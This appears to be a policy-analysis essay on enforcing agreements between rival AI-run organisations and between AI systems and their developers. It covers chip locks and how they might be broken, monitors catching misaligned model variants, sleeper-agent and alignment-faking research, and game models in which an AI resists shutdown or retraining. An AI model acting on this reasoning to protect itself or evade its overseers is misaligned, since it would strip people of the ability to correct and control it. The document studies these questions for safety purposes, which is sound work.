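Hardware that prevents copying would strengthen the arrangement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "single-instance enforcement" on certified chips among the defences against secret large-scale use of a model. In the simplest version, a chip would run the model only while it held a unique permit, and would have to erase the permit before another chip could receive it. Engineers could tie the permit to a key that the device derives from physical irregularities in its enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroyed the key. The owner might try to save the device's memory, pass on the permit and then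 restore the saved copy, which would still contain the permit. To detect the old copy, the device would need a counter that only goes up.

Such hardware could make some other remedies work better. A copy of an AI system is a poor hostage when other copies exist, but a system that cared about its own survival would place great value on the only copy able to run. Punishing the instance that broke a promise would also matter more if nobody could start a replacement.

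Shared keys are less useful to a state that acts through AI, because its soldiers, officials and existing weapons can act even when its chips are locked. The protection depends on how much of its strength the state would lose if the AI stopped.

### How strong the lock has to be

In the earlier example, the rising side could expect 7.2 from fighting next year, compared with 5 from keeping an equal split. Suppose it can't fight effectively without first breaking the locks on its chips, and a failed attempt destroys enough of them to cut its chance of winning from 90 to 10 percent. If war followed a failed attempt, it could expect only 0.8. It then gains by trying only if its chance of breaking the locks is above about 66 percent. If a failure left it with a 50 percent chance of winning, that threshold would fall to about 31 percent.

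Even a breakable lock can therefore keep the peace, as long as the rising side can't find out in advance whether its method of breaking the lock works. But a state with spare devices can test its method on them. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Inspectors would have to account for every sealed device, including the broken ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a government claimed to have lost some, the other parties could refuse to renew those devices' permits.

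Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but they don't know what each one would cost to open. Ansari expects a state's laboratories to be able to cut into a chip and rewire it, but probably not to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. James Petrie has proposed exploiting this limit by spreading about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for proper defences, and worries more about a state planting a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would weaken a whole production run at once.

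Testing a sample of the finished devices would catch large-scale sabotage. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, a 99 percent chance if there were 5,000, and a 0.1 percent chance if there were only one. Waging war would take many unlocked chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one. The stolen weights would then run on any unsealed computer, without the chip's restrictions.

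Safety training wouldn't protect a stolen model either. Gomes cites a study in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Spreading a model over many devices, so that no device ever held all of it, would force a thief to break into more of them. Even so, joint control seems better at limiting large-scale use of chips than at keeping a model secret.

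AI parties might be much better than human engineers at finding flaws. They still couldn't calculate a secret from too few shares, but they could attack the software that checks signatures, the encryption of the weights or the other key-holders. If every device shared a software flaw, a party that found it might unlock them all within hours. It could then refuse to sign the repair and be the only party free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

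The design allows different thresholds for different updates, so repairs could need fewer signatures than rule changes. The parties would then need a way to tell a repair from a disguised rule change. Using two guarantee processors from different makers would also help, because a flaw in one wouldn't be enough to break the joint control.

A party could avoid the locks by making its own chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state with its own factories could leave gradually this way, but others would have time to react. Unless the state already had hidden unlocked chips, producing replacements in large numbers might take years, so the lock makes the breakout time much longer than a promise to leave chips idle would.

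No country can yet make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could agree to preserve this dependence. How long it would last is uncertain. Ansari cites one assessment that puts China's chipmaking generations behind in key areas, and another that finds some of its chips close to recent Western designs.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

Joint control doesn't work for the weapons a state would need against the other key-holder, because no government would ask its rival for permission to shoot down the rival's missiles. The lock on these weapons has to open in response to events instead of the key-holders' approval. Patell and Guest take up the idea of "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack, for instance by allowing them to fire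 only after the enemy has struck.

Permissive action links, which stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are one precedent for locking weapons. But they protect a government against its own officers, and the government can still fire whenever it likes. An active shield would have to bind the government as well.

Patell and Guest set demanding conditions. Rivals must be able to confirm that a weapon has the lock, that nobody has removed it and that the owner isn't building replacements without it. Shields must make up enough of the arsenal that the owner couldn't attack with the rest. They must also be hard to trigger or block by deception, because the owner might fake an attack on itself to release the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. When the two sides negotiate the conditions for firing, each has reason to argue for conditions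 it secretly knows how to fake.

Petrie and colleagues note that if the lock depends on a special chip, it is also hard to ensure that nobody can swap the chip when war breaks out. An owner could prepare ordinary replacements in peacetime and install them in an afternoon.

AI might allow subtler limits. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI system can tell attack from defence and has learned to refuse offensive missions, though they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. It is also unclear whether destroying a launcher inside enemy territory, after the enemy has fired from it, counts as attack or defence. The drone's makers would have to settle such questions in advance with potential adversaries.

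A limit based on location is much simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its position. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that would disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. Such a limit might be easier for both sides to agree on and check, although an enemy could still try to feed the missile a false position.

Location limits suit interceptors and short-range drones, which can do their job over their owner's territory. With enough of these, a state could make a defence likely to succeed and an attack likely to fail, which would reassure a rival even if the locks weren't perfect. But a missile that stops working at the enemy's border can't retaliate. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence would have to keep some missiles without the limit, and its rival would want to know how many.

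## Agreements between AI systems and the people who run them

Rivals under joint control each hold part of the key, but a developer controls its own AI system alone. It can retrain, copy or delete the system, and choose almost everything the system sees. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law also favors the developer. An AI system is property, so the police and courts would help its owner shut it down.

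### Distrust in both directions

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the problem from the AI systems' side. They have no reason to believe people are looking after their interests, and no way to respond when people break their word.

The developer worries that the system will outgrow its control, and under Powell's test even a little growth can cause trouble. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of winning a conflict with its developer today, and shutting it down would waste only 5 percent of the benefits the two could share, because the developer could run a replacement. With the discount factor from the earlier example, the developer does better to act now if the system's chance will pass 6 percent next year in the harsh case, or 11 percent in the generous one. If the system were so useful that losing it wasted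 20 percent of the benefits, those limits would rise to 8 and 33 percent.

A developer may not be able to tell from testing when to act. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats halting a system as a loss to both sides that a believable promise would prevent. It finds that if a system's abilities are unrelated to its intentions, hiding those abilities is no evidence of bad intentions. This is presumably because a well-meaning system wants to avoid being halted as much as a hostile one does.

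### Why a conflict might have no limits

Goldstein expects some disputes between people and AI systems to be hard to settle by compromise because they are about power itself. A system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while a deal that lets it improve itself a little allows a small shift in power.

Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit. Enemies often restrain themselves without a formal agreement by settling on a focal point, a solution that each expects the other to choose. For example, China and the United States confined their fighting in the 1950s to Korea. He represents the choice with these payoffs, listing the row player's first.

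| | The other side wages total war | The other side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies can be that confident because each has civilians, cities and territory that the other could attack in return. AI systems may have none of these, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

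Goldstein's remedies follow from this diagnosis. Governments could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. They could also separate civilian from military AI, and publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems attacked that city. More radically, they could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or let them take part in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight one another.

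Some of these remedies work against others. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give AI systems a place where nobody could easily enforce a cap on their growth. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs so that they find it hard to combine against people, but then no single AI system could make peace on behalf of the rest. The democratic peace is a pattern among human states, and it may not hold when voters can copy themselves.

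### Giving AI systems the right to trade

Goldstein also suggests that people and AI systems would have more to lose from war if they traded with each other. He and Salib, a law professor, develop this idea in their article. They start with a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
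|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the people who run it are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack even though peace would be worth three times as much to each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

In their second game, a right not to be deleted keeps the AI from attacking, but only within narrow limits. People still exploit the AI but treat it less harshly, so it gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because attacking would bring it only 1,000. For this to work, the AI must get more than 1,000 and people must get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both.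 The right is also hard to believe in, because people lose whatever the AI gains from it and could repeal it later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue over it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing power for a medicine. Each bargain benefits both sides, and fines could deter an AI once it owned property, as they could deter an A-corp.

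Their payoffs show how much trade this would take. Suppose future trade is worth G to each side and ends if either attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + G, compared with 5,000 for attacking a peaceful partner, so trade has to be worth more than 2,000. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Each keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above

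1,000 / (G − 1,000)

That is 50 percent if G is 3,000, and 10 percent if G is 11,000. So trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and some trust is still necessary. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game, in which people can trust an AI only if it would lose by fighting.

### Whether trade would be enough

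Trade can restrain an AI party only while people have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last long after AI systems become better than people at everything, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. But people might not earn much. Suppose an AI could do a person's full day of work with one minute of computing. If it could earn $60 an hour by using that computing elsewhere, it would pay the person at most $1 for the day. If the minute were worth $500, it would pay up to $500. The argument therefore depends on computing power staying scarce. Cheaper chips would reduce the value of trade, while people would still be using land and electricity that the AI might want.

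Trade would also make AI systems richer, and they could use the money to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever these rights change an AI's behaviour, the expected change is for the better. That is a reasonable answer about incentives, but it doesn't avoid Ethelred's trap, because a system too weak to attack today could become strong enough by trading honestly for ten years.

Their model treats all AI systems as one player. *Human-AI Mutualism* describes what might happen if there were many competing variants. An aligned variant gives people a share x of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

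σ × q < x

If aligned variants give up 20 percent of their resources and monitors remove half of a cheat's resources, the monitors have to catch at least 40 percent of cheats. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population and would catch 80 percent when all of them were honest, their catch rate would fall to 40 percent once half the population was misaligned. Misaligned variants therefore die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more. An agreement with today's systems could fail because the aligned variants' share of the population had shrunk, even if no system had changed its mind.

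*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It considers the objection that a system could abandon the agreement once its rights were secure, and replies that AI systems would also need the agreement to protect them from one another. That might work among several systems of similar strength, but they could agree to protect one another and leave people out. Permanent ownership would also shift power immediately, because the developer, on signing, would lose its ability to retrain or delete the system.

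### Telling a real offer from a test

Any bargain requires the system to believe the offer, but developers routinely lie to their systems for good reasons, such as testing what a system would do with a fake chance to seize power. Suppose a developer offers a system a payment worth 10 to admit that its goals differ from what the developer intended, and the admission leaves the system worse off by 5. The system should accept only if the offer is more than 50 percent likely to be real. If 99 of every 100 such offers were fake, the developer would have to eliminate about 99 percent of the fakes before the system should accept.

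In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals for AI companies:

- Never deceive a system about the kinds of deal that they might one day want to make honestly, such as paying it to reveal its goals or its full abilities.
- Choose a reserved phrase, an "honesty string", and tell the truth whenever it appears. The company would filter the phrase out of what ordinary users type.
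- Compensate systems that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

These rules would still allow most safety tests, including fake chances to seize power. The third also covers cases the others miss. The company would owe compensation to a system that accepted a fake offer and suffered for it, so the system could treat doubtful offers as real with less risk. The company would have to save the model's weights, and ideally its instructions and context, to work out later what it owed. But Finnveden accepts that a company couldn't compensate a system for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world, and he doubts that any deal would help much against a system with such a chance.

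Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated administrators could use the reserved markers. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. Staff could report violations without fear of retaliation. The company would keep the weights of every model it had deployed, unless the model asked it not to.

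The draft allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between the markers in the text a model first learns from, because the model needs to see how people discuss the policy. A company may also test a model with false statements between the markers if the model has to withstand every possible input, but it must first train the model not to trust what appears there. So people cannot both be free to lie to a model in any way and be able to make it a believable offer.

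The section on compensation is much weaker. The company only "intends" to compensate AI systems, and only if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests. Forethought calls the draft a rough note and leaves open how a company could change the policy. That may be the draft's biggest gap, because an AI system has to believe that the policy will still be in force when payment is due. Finnveden expects public promises to be harder to abandon because breaking them is embarrassing, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development anyway.

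### Two offers and what followed

Researchers have already offered models deals, including one in the "sleeper agents" research, in which Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models to see whether they would hide their goals. According to a Redwood Research post, nobody followed through on the offer, even when the model confessed. The post recommends against repeating this.

Researchers had found that Claude sometimes concealed its disagreement with its training. Ryan Greenblatt then tested whether it would accept a deal to reveal this, and the researchers kept the main commitments they had made to it. But the original instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the real situation after Claude asked for more information. Finnveden suggests that future offers should warn the model that other things it has read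 may be untrue, but promise to keep these particular commitments.

Two experiments are a short track record, and the payments were so small that keeping the promise hardly tested the company. Later models may still learn from both cases, because public accounts of them may appear in training data.

### Promises an AI system could check

Public records matter because a developer would find it hard to fake years of discussion by thousands of people. Finnveden suggests that a system could also search the internet for evidence of a promise. A deceiver could pause the system after each search and invent a matching page, but this would be more work than preparing one false document. A secret digital key wouldn't solve the problem, because Finnveden knows of no way for today's language models to check one without an outside tool, and the developer controls the tools.

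A developer could also write part of its promise as a program that the system can read. For example, the developer might promise to lift some restrictions once the system has passed a year of safety checks. The program could state the exact conditions and publish a notice if they were met and the restrictions stayed in place. A mathematical proof could show that the program does what was specified, but not that the safety results fed into it are accurate or that anyone would act on the notice.

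People can also override a program that works. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a new version of the blockchain that returned the money to investors. This was probably fair, but an AI system could rely on a commitment enforced by a program only as long as people were willing to leave the program alone.

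Promises of money are easier to make credible. An independent trustee could hold the payment and be legally required to spend it as the system asked. The system would still have to verify that the trustee existed, but the developer could no longer keep the money by changing its policy.

### If courts are no longer stronger

All these arrangements need someone to make each side keep its word. At present, most of them depend on human institutions for both.

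| Arrangement | What holds people to it | What holds the AI system to it | If the AI party outgrows human institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to contract, own property and sue | Courts | Courts and the value of future trade | Only the value of trade is left |
| Compensation | Company policy, reputation, perhaps a trustee | The prospect of payment | The system can take more than people can pay |
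| Reserved phrase for honest offers | Logs, staff and whistleblowers | Nothing | People can still be believed, but have less to offer |
| Limits on growth | Laws that bind developers | Human control of chips and training | The limits end when the system can train its own successor |
| Separate territory | Treaties between states | Human armies | The territory becomes a protected base |

If an AI system became too powerful for a guarantor or court to hold it to its agreements, people would bear most of the loss. The system could enforce people's promises itself, but whether it kept its own would depend on its goals and on what it still needed from people. A court would have the added difficulty that its judges and police would belong to the weaker party.

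Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, strong enough to threaten people but not certain of winning. They say that weaker systems can be controlled without rights, and much stronger ones may have no reason to bargain. That middle range could be wide, as they think, or a fast-improving system could pass through it in a few months. In that case, courts would need most of those months to settle their first cases, so rights would help only if they were in place before such systems arrived. People would then have to grant rights while they could still control AI systems without them, when they have the least reason to do so.

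## Combining remedies: a worked case

Peace agreements usually combine several remedies, and an agreement between AI parties would probably need several too. Past civil wars give some idea of which remedies add to one another and in what order to put them in place.

### What combinations did for peace settlements

Walter lists 13 settlements that the two sides signed in civil wars ending between 1940 and 1992. Eleven promised specific shares of power. All five that also had an outside guarantor lasted, compared with two of the six without one. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, describes China's power-sharing terms as vague and Laos's coalition as one in name only, which could explain two of the four failures. But the specific agreements in Chad and Uganda also collapsed. Of the two settlements without power-sharing terms, the Dominican Republic's had a guarantor and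 lasted, and Greece's had none and failed.

Mozambique's peace settlement used both remedies. The government had accepted the RENAMO rebels' main political demands by January 1992, but the two sides didn't sign until October. In those months the government agreed to let outsiders enforce the transition, to build a new army from 15,000 soldiers of each side, and to leave RENAMO in the regions it held. Neither side began to demobilise until United Nations troops arrived, and neither had finished disarming when the country voted in 1994. The president won and refused to form a coalition. RENAMO kept control of the five provinces it had won and did not go back to war. Walter attributes its restraint to the soldiers and territory it still had.

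The two remedies may help at different times. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) found that power-sharing terms were associated with long-term success after mediation, while outside guarantees helped the parties carry out an agreement but didn't ensure a lasting peace. Mehler (2009), in *Peace and power sharing*, reports Walter's view that an agreement with more power-sharing needs less outside commitment. Mehler is wary of this view because an agreement can share power with a few chosen rebels and leave everyone else out.

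A more recent comparison is less encouraging about adding remedies together. Kumek, Duran and Çiçek (2026), in *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, scored 34 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. An agreement counts as a success if no year in the next 15 brought 25 or more battle deaths, and half of the 34 succeeded. No single provision was necessary. Sorting the agreements by their scores gives this result:

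| Agreement | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Broad power-sharing and strong outside help, largely carried out | 9 | 8 |
| Broad power-sharing and strong outside help, poorly carried out | 8 | 0 |
| One of the two or neither | 17 | 9 |

The combination made almost no difference on paper, since eight of 17 agreements succeeded with it and nine of 17 without it. The successes differed from the failures in whether the parties carried out the terms. That finding is partly circular, because nobody carries out an agreement once the war has restarted. Outsiders may also have given the most help where peace was hardest to keep. The results also depend on how success is defined. Walter says that Cambodia's 1991 agreement brought peace, but Kumek and colleagues count it as a failure because low-level fighting continued.

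Kumek and colleagues build on Mattes and Savun (2009), who distinguished provisions that reduce fear from those that raise the cost of returning to war. They add a third kind, which builds confidence as the parties see each other comply. An agreement between AI parties can use all three, provided that the other side can see each step.

### Two organisations growing at different speeds

Suppose two organisations run by AI systems are equally strong today. One, the leader, doubles its capability every four months, and the other, the follower, every six. Nobody is strong enough to overpower either. As in the earlier example, they share benefits worth 1 a year, or a total of 10 in today's value, and a war would destroy a fifth of that. Each could expect 4 from fighting now, or 5 from an equal split that lasted.

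*The breakdown test.* The leader's odds of winning reach 67 percent in a year, which fails the test in the harsh case and passes it in the generous one. A promise alone might not be enough. Two numbers tell the designers how much the remedies have to do:

- The leader can never gain more than 3 by breaking the equal split, because a war leaves at most 8 to win and the split is already worth 5 to it.
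- The follower does better to sign than to fight if it puts the total chance of a breach below about a third. This holds even if the breach comes after three years, roughly the worst time for it.

To calculate these numbers, both organisations have to disclose how fast they are growing. If the gap between them doubles in less than a year, the figures were wrong and they have to repeat the test.

*Naming the parties.* The agreement covers both organisations, all running copies of their systems and all successors. Each organisation is responsible for its agents' actions, even those it didn't order, and registers a fingerprint of every new model. This prevents either organisation from using a fresh copy to avoid the agreement, but it delays every update, and one agent's accident puts the whole organisation in breach. The warning sign is logged work by an unregistered model.

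Registration can't show that a new model still intends to comply. With a release every two months, a 1 percent chance per model of losing the commitment adds up to about 17 percent over three years, which is half the risk the follower can tolerate. A 2 percent chance per model adds up to 30 percent, nearly all of it. The rest of the design therefore shouldn't depend on a model's intention to comply.

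*Choosing what to verify.* The organisations register all their advanced chips and agree not to start a large training run unless both sign off. They don't try to verify each other's algorithms, because algorithms can't be counted, and they treat tests of each other's models as extra evidence. The register has the drawback of showing each side which of the other's sites to target. The leader can also keep improving its methods, so the gap keeps growing. Warning signs include factory records that don't match the chips on site and a site that uses more electricity than its registered chips need.

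### Locks before sacrifices

Mozambique's armies waited for foreign soldiers before they demobilised. No outside force will protect the organisations in this case, so a shared key has to do so, and it has to be working before either gives up anything else. They seal their chips in matching batches, so that neither has all its chips locked while the other's are free. The chips then run only with a monthly permit that both organisations have signed.

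Suppose, as before, that a failed attempt to break the locks would leave the leader with a 10 percent chance of winning. Even if it would be certain to win without the locks, it gains by attacking only if it thinks its chance of breaking them is above 58 percent. In return, each organisation gives the other the power to halt its work by refusing to sign. Both also depend on hardware that nobody has yet built for this purpose. Missing devices would be a warning, as would an organisation sending unusually many for repair.

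*The deposit* makes up for an imperfect lock. If x is the leader's estimate of its chance of breaking the locks, an attack when it is at its strongest is worth 0.8 + 7.2x, so the deposit has to be at least

7.2x − 4.2

| Leader's estimate of its chance of breaking the locks | Deposit needed, in years of the shared benefits |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 60% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 100% (the locks are useless) | 3 |

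Planning for 75 percent looks prudent, but it requires a deposit of 1.2, more than two years of the leader's own income. The holder only has to be able to destroy the deposit, even if it is weaker than the leader. The follower could therefore host the chips itself, provided they run only with the leader's key. The follower would place an equal deposit with the leader, so that it would lose as much as the leader if it invented a breach. If newer chips halved the value of the leader's deposit to 0.6, that deposit would be enough only while the leader thought its chance of breaking the locks was below 67 percent.

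*The stages* come last, when the organisations reduce whatever the locks don't cover, such as weapons and older chips. The earlier limit of 40 percent a step was for equally effective weapons, but each of the leader's weapons becomes more effective as its systems improve. If the leader is r times as capable as the other organisation, and both start a stage with equal numbers, the largest safe cut is 1 − 0.6r without a deposit and about 1 − 0.29r with a deposit of 1.2.

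| Months after signing | Largest safe cut without a deposit | With a deposit of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 71% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 15% | 59% |
| 9 | None | 51% |
| 12 | None | 42% |
| 21 | None | 2% |

The deposit more than doubles the time in which the two can disarm on equal terms. After that, the leader would have to keep fewer weapons than the follower, half as many after one year and a quarter as many after two. Both organisations become less able to defend themselves against anyone else, and neither should disarm completely. RENAMO survived the president's refusal to share power because it hadn't given up everything. If a party asks to postpone its stage soon after its test results jump, the other has good reason to stop disarming.

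### When inspection can't be trusted

Suppose instead that the follower sees a 40 percent chance that the leader has hidden enough chips to fight with. The follower can tolerate at most a one-third chance, and most of the design can't lower its estimate. Hidden chips have no locks, and a leader that has them loses less when the follower destroys its deposit. They matter more after each stage of disarmament, and tests of the declared models may reveal nothing about a system that runs on them.

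The organisations can fall back on early payments, because the follower can see whether a payment has arrived. The follower could take all the shared benefits for three years and a fifth of them after that. This deal is worth about 4.2 to the follower, slightly more than the 4 it expects from fighting, and 5.8 to the leader. After three years the leader receives 80 percent, which is as much as it could win in a war even if it were certain of victory, so the size of its lead no longer matters as long as a war would still destroy a fifth of everything.

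The arrangement is weakest in its first three years. The leader would do better to attack if its odds passed 81 percent after one year or 90 percent after two, which would happen if its capability were actually doubling faster than about every 3.4 months. The follower's margin is so thin that it can accept only about a 9 percent chance of this. A missed payment would be an unmistakable warning, but after a year the follower's own odds would already have fallen to a third or less. The follower ends up with a fifth of the benefits when it could have had half, so it has good reason to pay for better inspection.

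### When the lead arrives within weeks

Suppose inspection works, but the leader might find a method within three weeks that would make it certain to win. Monthly inspections and the stages are then both too slow to help. Payments don't help either. The shared benefits over three weeks come to about 0.06, and the follower can't believe any promise that leaves it with more than 2 after that, because the leader could get 8 by winning.

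Only the remedies already in place count, which are the locks and the deposit. A system that can suddenly disable a rival's networks may also be able to get through the locks. If the discovery raised the leader's chance of breaking the locks from 75 to 90 percent, the deposit would have to be 2.3 instead of 1.2. If the war also destroyed nothing, the deposit would have to be about 4.1, or eight years of the leader's share.

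The rule that both must sign large training runs is more useful, because it applies before the lead exists. The follower can refuse to sign until it has seen what a run is for, though this slows progress for both. But the rule doesn't cover a better algorithm that runs on permitted chips. If the follower would lose everything should the leader find one, it does better to fight now unless it thinks the chance of that is below one in five.

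### Remedies that fail together

With the locks, a smaller deposit is enough, and the deposit gives the organisations more time to disarm. These gains hold only if a single mistake can't defeat several remedies.

| What goes wrong | Shared key | Deposit of chips | Stages | Early payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader hides chips | Fails | Weaker | Unsafe as declared forces shrink | Work if the growth forecast is right |
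| The leader grows faster than forecast | Works | Works if it covers the largest possible gain | Cuts become too large | Fail |
| One flaw opens every sealed device | Fails | Fails if the holder can use the chips | Unsafe if the parties relied on the locks | Work |
| A new model drops the commitment | Works | Works | Work | Work |

Hidden chips weaken the combination most, because the key, the deposit and the stages all rely on the same register. Suppose each of the three remedies fails to prevent a breach 30 percent of the time. If the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together about 3 percent of the time. If hidden chips caused all the failures, the three would fail together 30 percent of the time, and the second and third remedies would add no protection.

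A second way of checking the register would therefore help more than a fourth remedy that relied on it. Suppose the follower assumes that the leader will hide chips if it can. One count that misses hidden chips half the time leaves a 50 percent chance of a hidden stock, which is too high for the follower to accept. Two independent checks that each miss half the time, such as factory records and informants, would both miss the chips only a quarter of the time, and the follower could sign. The checks would have to be separate, though, because an informant who learned about the chips from the factory's records would add nothing.
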